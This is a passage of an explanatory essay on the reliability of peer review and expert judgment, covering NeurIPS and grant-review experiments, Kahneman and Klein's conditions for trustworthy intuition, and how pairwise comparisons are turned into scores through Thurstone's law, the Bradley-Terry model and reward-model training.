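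This doesn't mean the reviewers were rating at random. NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, so the experiment included no really bad ones. In 2021, the statistician Elena Erosheva and colleagues replied that agreement statistics often fall to zero when all the applications in a group are strong, even if reviewers agree reasonably well about applications in general.

The intraclass correlation can fall even when reviewers' accuracy stays the same, because it measures differences between applications as a share of all variation. Suppose the quality of applications to a funder has a variance of 3, and reviewers' errors have a variance of 7. The correlation is 3 ÷ 10, or .30. If we keep only the strongest applications, the variance in quality might fall to 0.5. The variance of the errors is still 7, so the correlation drops to 0.5 ÷ 7.5, or .07.

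The reply is a better defense of the reviewers than of their decisions. Funders can usually reject hopeless applications without help, but they have to draw the line among the strong ones. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) cites an analysis of NIH grants in which reviewers' scores helped to predict a project's later success only at the very top. Between the best 2% and the best 20%, the scores were barely better than guessing, and NIH's cutoff usually falls between 10% and 20%.

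*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for weaker applications but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Part of this gap arises because top applications averaged between 1.0 and 1.9, just on the fundable side of the 2.0 cutoff, so a small difference in scores could make two reviewers disagree about funding. Reviewers' actual scores differed more for the weaker applications.

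Funders usually rely on panels instead of single reviewers, and panels discuss the applications. In 2012, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues reported an experiment in Finland in which two panels scored the same 65 medical proposals. The kappa between the panels' final scores was .23. It was also .23 when the researchers ignored the discussion and averaged the individual reviewers' scores, so discussion had not increased agreement between the panels.

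The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, where each reviewer scored an application once. It found average intraclass correlations between .50 and .65, below a common standard of .75 for good reliability. It also cites earlier figures of .17 to .37 for single reviewers at the US National Science Foundation. At those levels, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach .75.

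### Estimating noise without a second committee

Judging hundreds of papers twice takes a lot of reviewers' time, so Huang tried to use ordinary reviews to estimate how often two committees would disagree. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews and decisions. Huang used 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 to estimate how much reviewers' scores vary for the same paper, then simulated a second committee for each paper. In the simulation, the two committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend over the nine years, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

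These estimates are probably a little low. When Huang tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, but the actual figure was 26.6%. In the simulation, the same scores always led to the same decision. Letting the decision vary for the same scores raised the prediction to 25.7%.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, measured something closer to a pairwise comparison. They took the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and compared pairs of papers from the same conference. When the first reviewer of one paper gave a higher score than the first reviewer of the other, the second reviewers' scores put the papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

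The 61% agreement is lower than the 71–73% for people comparing AI answers, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The two papers' first reviewers were usually different people, so a better paper could lose to a worse one just because it drew a harsher reviewer. People who read and compared both papers would probably agree more often.

### Reviewers who notice different things

Scores don't show whether two reviewers saw the same faults and weighed them differently, or saw different faults. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used AI to break the public reviews from the 2021 experiment into separate claims. Only 34.3% of one committee's claims also came up in the other committee's reviews, and 81% of the issues were each raised by only one reviewer. They estimate that one reviewer mentions about 6% of the issues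 that a long series of reviewers would eventually find.

The papers clearly contradicted 18.2% of the reviewers' criticisms that could be checked against them. This figure may overstate how often the reviewers were wrong, because the check used the final versions, and some authors had probably fixed the problems by then.

If reviewers disagree because they overlook things, reminding them should help. Liu and colleagues grouped past criticisms into about 100 questions, such as whether a paper compares its method with good alternatives. They wanted questions that two reviewers are more likely to both raise when they review the same paper than when they review different papers. An AI model then answers the questions for each new paper and gives the answers to the reviewers.

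A checklist like this makes reviewers' scores vary less, but it can also push all of them in the same wrong direction. The average squared error includes both effects:

error = variance between committees + (shared bias)²

Adding reviewers reduces the first term but not the second. In a simulation with AI reviewers, the checklist cut the error of a three-person committee by 58% on NeurIPS papers and 21% on ICLR papers. Committees without the checklist caught up at about ten reviewers for NeurIPS and five for ICLR, because their errors continued to average out while the checklist's bias remained.

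The researchers also asked 20 people to rank sets of three NeurIPS papers. Without the checklist, participants ordered 48% of pairs differently from the conference's reviewers, about what guessing would produce. With it, they ordered 22% differently, a large improvement in a small study. Because the checklist came from NeurIPS reviews and the correct order came from NeurIPS scores, this shows that the checklist helped people judge as NeurIPS reviewers do, whether or not those reviewers were right.

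The same caution applies to AI reviewers. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four language models, all now outdated, compare papers in pairs, using a rubric they had chosen for how well it predicted citations. They counted each model's top quarter of papers as accepted. Models from the same company disagreed less often than the human committees at NeurIPS did, but some pairs from different companies disagreed more often than they would have by choosing papers at random.

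Zhao and colleagues take the greater consistency as evidence that the system is reliable enough to guide revisions. But two copies of one model have the same biases, so they can make the same mistake. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted whichever papers listed the most references would always agree, but their choices would be worthless.

In *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment* (2024), Lawrence concluded that consistent mistakes can do more harm than inconsistent ones. When a committee rejects a good paper by chance, its author can submit it elsewhere, and at least 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other venues. But if every conference used the same AI reviewer, a paper it undervalued would be rejected everywhere.

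### One quality or several standards?

Perhaps reviewers disagree because each paper has a certain quality, which they perceive with a lot of error. Or perhaps they judge papers by different criteria, several of which are legitimate.

Arbuzov and colleagues show how much the first explanation can account for. They simulated a conference in which every paper has one quality and every reviewer sees it with random error, and they set the size of the error to match the .55 correlation from 2014. A second simulated committee accepted 50.5% of the papers the first had accepted, almost exactly as in the real experiments, although they had not fitted the model to that result.

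However, the simulation would work equally well if the "errors" were differences in taste. A reviewer who loves bold ideas raises the score of one bold paper, while the next bold paper goes to someone who cares more about careful proofs. Across the conference, these differences in taste look like random error. Arbuzov and colleagues also define quality as whatever reviewers' judgments have in common, so a prejudice that every reviewer shared would count as quality.

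In the Norwegian grant data, stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. This is weaker evidence that reviewers disagree because of error than it seems, because the figure measures only whether some reviewers are generally further from their colleagues than others. A reviewer with unusual standards may agree with colleagues about most applications and disagree only when those standards matter, and the analysis would not count that as a stable difference.

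There is direct evidence for both explanations. A reviewer who misses an incorrect proof, or criticizes a paper for omitting something it contains, has made a mistake by any standard. But Beygelzimer and colleagues report a survey in which NeurIPS authors ranked their own submissions, and co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. They knew the papers far better than any reviewer, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreement, though some of the papers may have been nearly equal in quality.

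Adding reviewers helps if the disagreement comes from error. In the simulation, raising the number of reviews from three to eight increased the chance of accepting a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% from 74% to 90%. If the disagreement comes from reviewers having different standards, someone still has to decide which standard the conference should use.

Cortes and Lawrence suggest asking reviewers for separate scores for clarity, rigour, significance and originality, and letting the program committee decide how much each counts. This would make the choice of standards explicit, but reviewers might still disagree about each score. In 2014, reviewers also had to say whether a paper could have a major impact, and the two committees' answers to that narrower question correlated at only .27.

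The NeurIPS experiments show how much a decision depends on the choice of reviewers, but not how much of that dependence is error. Having the same reviewers judge the same papers again months later would have helped to separate error from differences in standards, but neither experiment did this.

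## When can intuitive expert judgment be trusted?

Two committees that always agreed could still both be wrong. To decide whether to trust an expert who can't state any criteria, it helps to know how they learned to judge and whether anything would have exposed their mistakes.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, is the best-known account of when expert intuition can be trusted. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts whose intuition works, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing where intuition fails. They expected to disagree, but after several years of discussion they found that they agreed on most of the important questions.

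### Fire crews, nurses, clinicians and traders

Klein's tradition, called naturalistic decision making, studies experts at work. In research published in 1986, he and his colleagues studied how fire commanders decide what to do under time pressure. They expected commanders to compare just two options, but the commanders usually considered only one. A commander recognized the kind of fire, and a plausible action came to mind. He imagined carrying it out in that building and went ahead if it seemed to work. If he saw a problem, he adjusted the plan, and he considered another only if he couldn't fix the first. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

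Other researchers in this tradition interviewed nurses who could tell that a newborn baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first, the nurses couldn't say how they knew. The interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers later used the cues to create a training programme for new nurses.

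Kahneman's tradition, known as heuristics and biases, grew out of a 1954 review by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which simple statistical formulas nearly always predicted outcomes better than clinicians did. Kahneman read it while he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After interviewing a candidate, he felt sure how well that person would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure. He called this feeling the illusion of validity.

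The two traditions also measured experts against different standards. Klein's colleagues usually counted people as experts if their peers did, while Kahneman's compared experts with the best prediction possible from the same information. A clinician can predict better than every novice but still worse than a formula. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) adds that the two camps had studied different fields. Decision researchers had mainly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive psychologists had concentrated on static subjects such as physics.

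### Regularity and practice

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory that contains the answer. On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

Recognition can produce skilled judgments only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning it contains cues with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Burning buildings probably show early signs of collapse, and an experienced fire commander has had many chances to learn them. A share trader has plenty of practice but little to learn from it, because if public information could predict a share's future price, the current price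 would already reflect that information.

Kahneman and Klein call a regular environment "high-validity". The term describes only the environment, so a beginner in a high-validity environment may still judge badly.

A regular environment can also be very uncertain. In poker, a player can play a hand correctly and still lose it. Suppose a player learns to spot an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time. The bet gains 20 cents per dollar on average, but over 10 such bets the player still has about a one in six chance of losing more often than winning. Over 100 bets, the chance falls to about 2%. The cue that identifies the bet is valid throughout, but the player needs many hands to learn that it is.

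The amount of practice people need varies widely. One estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, but Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that some players have become grandmasters in 3,000. They also describe an experiment that suggests how practice changes judgment. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Trainees did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, even though it was accurate. Only some of the listed features mattered for the diagnosis. The experienced doctors seem to have been better at finding those by looking, so a written list of criteria may distract experts even if it helps beginners.

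### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein use a puzzle to show that people can be confident in a wrong intuition. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. About half of students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective universities. They could have checked their answer in seconds, but didn't because it felt right.

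A wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, not on its quality. Several weak cues that repeat each other can therefore make someone very confident.

Some experts know how far to trust themselves. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time, but when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. Meteorologists forecast the same kind of event every day and soon find out whether they were right. Their confidence is informative because they work under these conditions, so an outsider still has to check for such conditions before relying on an expert's confidence.

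Expertise also varies between tasks within the same job. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed, but not at judging whether its shares are too cheap. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It encourages overconfidence because success at one task makes the expert feel competent at the other.

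Shanteau's review of earlier research shows the same pattern across whole professions:

| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
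| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau found that experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when they had a lot of experience and good feedback, and when the thing they were judging stayed the same. Most of the professions in the second row have to predict what people will do, and people, unlike soil samples, can change their behaviour after the expert has judged them.

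### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes between kind and wicked learning environments in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002). A kind environment gives people accurate and timely feedback, while in a wicked one feedback is missing or misleading, so people may learn nothing or become confident in something false.

Hogarth gives the example of a physician in the early 20th century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them the disease, so every new case seemed to confirm his skill. David Didau, who writes about teaching, quotes Hogarth's comparison of doctors with meteorologists, whose forecasts don't affect the weather. A doctor acts on a diagnosis, and the treatment changes what the doctor sees next.

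Missing feedback can mislead people too. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hire perform, but not how the people they rejected would have performed. Suppose 80% of applicants would do the job well. A manager who hired by tossing a coin would see about 80% of new employees succeed, and could easily take this as proof of good judgment.

### Political forecasts

The political scientist Philip Tetlock tested experts in a field where feedback is slow and unclear. Mack's *Generalists in Foresight* reports that Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 experts over about 20 years. The experts typically gave probabilities for three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping its position or strengthening it.

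*Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book, reports that the experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome a 33% chance. The experts beat a group of undergraduates but were no more accurate on their own subjects than on others. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible, and illustrated this by asking readers to imagine the 20th century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been born female.

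Tetlock's own results suggest that political events do contain some usable cues. Experts who drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories, whom he called foxes, did better than "hedgehogs", who applied one big idea to everything. Caution alone might explain why foxes were better calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 10% chance happened closer to 10% of the time. But foxes were also better at giving high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't. It is hard to see how they could have had that advantage if there were no usable cues.

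Later work found an advantage for specialists as well, though only on some questions. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders. This advantage rests on very few events. The researchers calculated that it would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and that a nuclear war before then would have eliminated it.

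### Objections to the two conditions

Kahneman and Klein's argument about political forecasting is close to circular, because they inferred that the environment was irregular partly from how badly experts did in it. If experts' performance is the only evidence of how regular an environment is, regularity can't explain that performance.

This circularity can be avoided if the predictability of a task can be measured separately. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) compared forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The predictability of each task predicted the accuracy of the forecasts very well, and accuracy varied much more between tasks than between forecasters. But this method works only because thermometers and rain gauges record the right answer. Nobody has a similar record of how good past essays were, so nobody can measure how well the cues in an essay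 predict its quality.

The conditions are also vague. Kahneman and Klein require "sufficiently high validity" and an "adequate" opportunity to learn, but give no threshold for either. In their own example, baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn, yet they overlooked important statistics and let a player's looks influence them. The test isn't much use beforehand if critics can always find a fault in the feedback after an expert fails. They could say the scouts' feedback was poor, for instance, because a young player's career takes years to unfold and scouts rarely see what a rejected player could have done.

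Larrick and Feiler raise a different problem, which is that people don't have to learn everything from their own mistakes. They can learn that a mushroom is poisonous without eating it, and medical students start with the results of thousands of past studies. An expert with little personal feedback may therefore deserve trust if the profession has tested what it teaches. But professions can also pass on errors for a long time. Doctors practised bloodletting for centuries, and a student who learned it well would have earned the respect of other doctors.

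### When other people's verdicts are the only feedback

Chick sexers can check their judgments against the bird's actual sex, but trainees learning to judge quality often find out only whether more experienced judges agree with them.

Such a trainee may satisfy both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Colleagues with settled tastes are a regular environment, and they give quick, clear verdicts. With enough practice, the trainee will develop a real skill, but it is skill at predicting what colleagues will approve. The trainee's confidence may even be well calibrated, since the colleagues usually do approve. If they all overrate ornate prose, the trainee will learn to overrate it too, and no feedback will reveal the mistake.

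Researchers in Klein's tradition face this problem when they rely on peers to identify experts. Kahneman and Klein therefore require evidence that the peers' consensus reflects objective success. A fire captain's colleagues, for example, can see how far the fire spread. Larrick and Feiler give the contrasting example of an astrologer, who may reason consistently and eloquently without predicting better than anyone else.

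If quality is whatever good judges approve, as Hume thought, then a trainee is right to learn their verdicts. But the trainee still has to learn from good judges, and agreeing with the ones nearby doesn't show that they are good.

### A code reviewer, a fiction editor and a paid rater

Most jobs that involve judging quality mix verdicts that someone can check with verdicts that nobody can.

A code reviewer reads changes to a program before they go into use. If the reviewer thinks a change will crash the program, a test can check this in minutes, and bug reports later reveal some of what the reviewer missed. This feedback makes for a fairly kind environment. The environment is less kind for security, because the reviewer gets no sign of a missed vulnerability until someone attacks it. It may take years to find out whether code is easy to modify, and by then other people have usually rewritten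 parts of it. On elegance, the reviewer mostly learns the team's taste. An experienced reviewer's hunch about a crash therefore deserves more trust than the same person's equally confident hunch about elegance.

**A fiction editor** chooses which novels to publish. The editor eventually sees sales figures, but they measure popularity, and the Music Lab experiment showed how much popularity can depend on what other people happened to choose first. The editor also affects sales, because a novel the editor loves may get a bigger advertising budget. Its success then seems to confirm the editor's taste, much as new typhoid cases seemed to confirm the physician's predictions. The editor usually never learns how a rejected novel would have sold, though occasionally one succeeds elsewhere. Even if sales were a perfect measure of quality, an editor who publishes ten novels a year would learn as slowly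 as the poker player with ten bets. Smaller judgments are easier to check. An editor who thinks readers will lose track of the plot in chapter four can give the chapter to a few readers and ask them what happened.

A paid rater who compares two chatbot answers about how to treat a rash, for example, never learns whether the rash got better. Any feedback is likely to come from comparing the rater's choices with those of other raters or the company's staff. If keeping the job depends on agreeing with these people, it makes sense for the rater to pick the answer they would probably pick. Visible features such as length and neat formatting could help the rater guess which answer that is, whether or not these features make an answer better.

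The rater still has useful skills. Kahneman and Klein point out that everyone has some intuitive expertise from ordinary life, such as hearing tension in a familiar voice. A rater has probably read thousands of explanations and often noticed straight away when one was confusing. That is decent practice for judging which of two answers is easier to follow, but poor practice for judging which one gives the correct dose of a drug. If the aim is only to find out which answer the rater likes, the rater needs no training.

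The rater is thus expert at judging some aspects of a single comparison and not others, but the choice doesn't show which aspects the rater relied on. A company can improve the feedback by letting raters run the code or look up the dose before they choose. It can also mix in questions with known answers to see who gets them right. A good score on those questions is a reason to trust the rater on similar ones, but it is much weaker evidence that the rater can recognize a good short story.

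## How do comparisons become a score?

A rater's choice shows only which of two answers the rater preferred, but training requires a number for every answer. Engineers get this number with a method that is almost a century old and was first applied to things like handwriting and children's drawings.

### Thurstone's law

The psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that a ruler can't, such as the excellence of someone's handwriting. His 1927 paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions may choose differently, so a specimen can't make the same impression every time. Thurstone supposed that its impressions scatter around a most common value, and he called the size of the scatter its discriminal dispersion.

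If specimens A and B are close in quality, their impressions overlap and the worse one sometimes wins. If they are far apart, it almost never does. The share of comparisons that A wins therefore indicates how far apart they are:

S_A − S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

S_A and S_B are the specimens' positions on the scale, and σ_A and σ_B are their dispersions. x is A's share of wins, converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so it is 0 if A wins half the time and 0.71 if A wins 76% of the time. The correlation r accounts for impressions that affect each other. It is positive if a judge in a generous mood thinks better of both specimens, and negative if a very fine specimen makes the other look worse.

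Thurstone's simplest version assumes that r is zero and that all the dispersions are equal. Using the dispersion as the unit of measurement, the law becomes:

S_A − S_B = 1.4142 × x

A specimen that wins 76% of the time is then 1 unit ahead, and one that wins 92% is 2 units ahead. If one specimen won every time, the formula would give no finite distance, so the method works only because judges are inconsistent. Thurstone called the scale "at best an artificial construct" and didn't claim that it existed inside anyone's head.

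### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model that is easier to calculate. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way to score tournaments, and chess ratings still use a version of it. If A and B have scores s_A and s_B, then:

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) ÷ (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give each item a 50% chance. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

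Suppose that judges compare essay A with essay B 40 times, and B with C 40 times, but nobody compares A with C.

| Pair | Wins | Odds | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 30, B 10 | 3 to 1 | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| B and C | B 24, C 16 | 1.5 to 1 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make these results most probable. If we set C's score at 0, B gets 0.41 and A gets 1.50. The model can now predict the missing comparison. A is 1.50 points ahead of C, so A should win 82% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives the same answer, since 3 × 1.5 is 4.5, and odds of 4.5 to 1 are a probability of 82%. This prediction could be wrong. If judges compared A with C and A won only half the time, no set of scores would fit all three results.

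Setting C's score at 0 was arbitrary. Scores of 100, 100.41 and 101.50 would predict the same results, because the predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Three bad essays could therefore get the same scores as three good ones.

The gap between two items' scores measures how consistently people choose one over the other, which isn't quite the same as how much better it is. If people compare two copies of a letter and one has a typo, nearly everyone will choose the clean copy. The model will then put a wide gap between their scores, although the difference is trivial.

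### Training a reward model

A table of essay scores is no help with an essay that nobody has compared. A reward model has to calculate a score from the text itself. Engineers usually build one by taking a trained language model and replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r. They then adjust the network to reduce this loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

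Here x is the prompt, and σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t) is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the person's choice. It is 0.69 if the two answers have equal scores, 0.13 if the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind. Training changes the model most when it gave a high probability to the answer the person rejected.

Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their statistical survey of RLHF that comparisons can determine only differences in reward. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score for one prompt wouldn't change the loss. A poem that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer about medicine that scores 3.

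Thurstone expected judges to compare each pair often enough to show what proportion of the time each item won. Training data often contains only one verdict per pair, so the network has to infer from similar pairs how close the two answers were in quality. Some raters do say how close they were. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that Anthropic's early data used an eight-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better. But almost everyone reduces such ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

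### Is comparing more reliable than grading?

Exam researchers have studied this question in schools, using a method they call comparative judgement. Teachers see two pieces of work at a time and choose the better one, and software turns their choices into scores.

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported a reliability of .97 for 564 geography essays judged by 23 teachers and examiners. The essays could form 158,766 pairs, so the software had to choose which ones to show. It was adaptive: it tended to pair essays with similar scores so far, because a close comparison gives more information than one with an obvious winner.

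Adaptive pairing also inflates the reliability figure. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce a figure above .8 from random data. Suppose a coin toss decides every comparison. Some essays win their first few comparisons by luck, and the software then stops pairing them with the losers. Later comparisons do little to close the gap, so a difference produced by luck looks like a difference in quality.

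In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) found the same problem with real English essays. In their final figures, adaptive pairing gave a reliability of .97, which fell to .84 when they corrected it by having judges compare every essay in a subset with every other. Random pairing gave .72, but its scores agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. The developers of the adaptive software later modified their algorithm, and *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* recounts the dispute.

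Comparative judgement can be reliable with relatively few comparisons. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. For 100 essays, that is 500 comparisons out of a possible 4,950. They also recommend requiring a reliability of .8 instead of the usual .7.

The method combines many people's opinions, while an ordinary exam essay usually gets one marker, so none of this shows that people judge better when they compare. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated the two effects using 150 essays that 17 examiners had also marked in the normal way. For each real comparison, they took one examiner's marks for the same two essays and counted the higher mark as a win. They fitted scores to these reconstructed comparisons.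 The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with the pupils' other results in English.

| Method | Examiner time per essay | English coursework | English literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One marker | 7 minutes | .48 | .54 |
| Average of two markers | 14 minutes | .56 | .62 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 minutes | .57 | .61 |
| Comparisons reconstructed from marks | 94 minutes | .56 | .65 |
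| Average of 17 markers | 119 minutes | .66 | .74 |

Real comparisons did better than a single marker, but the reconstructed ones did about as well as the real ones, so putting two essays side by side doesn't seem to have improved anyone's judgment. The benefit came from having more judgments and from a statistical model that cancels out differences in harshness, and examiners could get both from ordinary marks. Comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes, but each essay needed about 13 comparisons, so the method took more time than double marking. It predicted the other results no better.

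However, these examiners were used to giving marks. People who rate chatbot answers may have no shared idea of what 7 out of 10 means, so comparing might help them more. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that people judging image captions were faster when they compared captions than when they rated them. They also agreed more when comparing, even after the researchers converted the ratings into wins and losses.

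*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports a larger difference for AI judges. Two language models judged six possible replies to each of 300 situations. Their judgments correlated at .71 when they compared replies directly and .36 when they scored each reply separately. By the Spearman-Brown formula, reaching a reliability of .8 would take about seven separate scores per reply, but fewer than two comparisons. Some of the extra agreement could come from shared bias, but the comparisons also matched human rankings more often, 73% of the time versus 63–69% for separate scores.

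### What the judges respond to

Judges who compare whole pieces of work can apply their own standard, and they may count things that shouldn't matter. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022) describes an experiment with exam papers in physical education, marked out of 60. Volunteers copied out papers so that two versions differed in only one respect, and ten experienced examiners ranked the papers in packs of four. No examiner saw both versions of the same paper.

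Removing crossings-out or correcting the spelling changed scores by only about one mark. But papers with more legible handwriting gained the equivalent of nearly five marks, and papers lost about five when the researchers replaced some wrong answers with blanks, even though both earn nothing under the official mark scheme. These are rough estimates because there were only ten papers for each feature, and the handwriting effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

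One examiner reported trying to ignore handwriting. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes earlier trials in which judges seldom mentioned superficial features. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study suggests that this isn't strong evidence that such features had no influence.

Essay length was no more of a problem for comparisons than for marks in Benton and Gallacher's data. Very short essays scored badly under both methods, and very long ones scored no better than average-length ones.

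Who makes the comparisons also matters. In *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment* (Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot, 2025), three groups, including crowdworkers and trained raters, compared the same 25 essays by learners of English and explained their choices. The explanations suggested that the groups' scores were not equally valid. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* cites an experiment in which people without mathematical training couldn't even produce a reliable ranking of written accounts of mathematical proof.

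### When no set of scores fits

The Bradley-Terry model assumes everything lies on one scale, but a group's choices may not fit any scale even if each member is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three essays A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Choices that go round in a circle like this are called intransitive. If the judges compare every pair equally often, the model gives all three essays the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair when the actual split is two to one.

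Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some set of scores can reproduce people's choices, minimizing the standard loss on unlimited data recovers the correct probability for every pair that people compare. Otherwise, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry approximation, the one that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones) averaged over the compared pairs.

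Because of that average, the pairs that people compare most often count most, so whoever chooses the pairs can determine the ranking. If the three judges compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the model would rank A first, C second and B last. It would predict that A beats C 57% of the time, even though two of the three judges prefer C.

More data doesn't solve this problem. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices fitted the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when they didn't. The scores got equally close to the best approximation in both cases.

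Pukdee and colleagues also found that the Bradley-Terry model can represent people's preferences if and only if a process like the following could produce them. Each prompt has a pool of winning answers and a pool of losing answers, and each comparison draws one answer from each pool independently. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of its share of the winning pool divided by its share of the losing pool. For example, an answer that makes up 6% of winners and 2% of losers scores ln 3, or about 1.10.

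Pooling judges with different tastes can hide their disagreement, even when the model fits. If half the judges nearly always prefer A and the other half nearly always prefer B, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if no judge had a preference. Thurstone anticipated this problem and thought it safe to apply his law to a group only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular elements of a specimen.

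Lambert adds that one person's preferences can be intransitive when the choice is complicated, and can change during labelling. A reward model still has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else into one number.

### How many comparisons does it take?

Pukdee and colleagues show that the amount of data needed depends on two things besides the model's complexity. One is the margin, the true gap between two answers' scores. If the gap is wide, the model can put the answers in the right order even if it estimates the gap badly.

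The scores also depend on connectivity, which describes how well the compared pairs cover the differences that the model will later have to judge. If people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, the results can't show whether A is better than C, no matter how many times people repeat the same comparisons.

For a reward model, connectivity compares any two scoring rules that the model could learn:

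λ = smallest value of (average squared disagreement about gaps in compared pairs) ÷ (variance of the difference between their scores on test answers)

If λ is near zero, two rules can give very different scores to new answers while agreeing about nearly everything in the training data. The researchers prove that, with high probability:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C ÷ (k² × λ)

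This holds for any positive k. D is a constant, and C grows with the model's complexity and shrinks with more comparisons. Halving the connectivity doubles the last term, and halving the margin k quadruples it. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so a model can do well despite low connectivity if the rule it needs is easy to learn.

To test the idea on real data, the researchers trained four reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests to chatbots.

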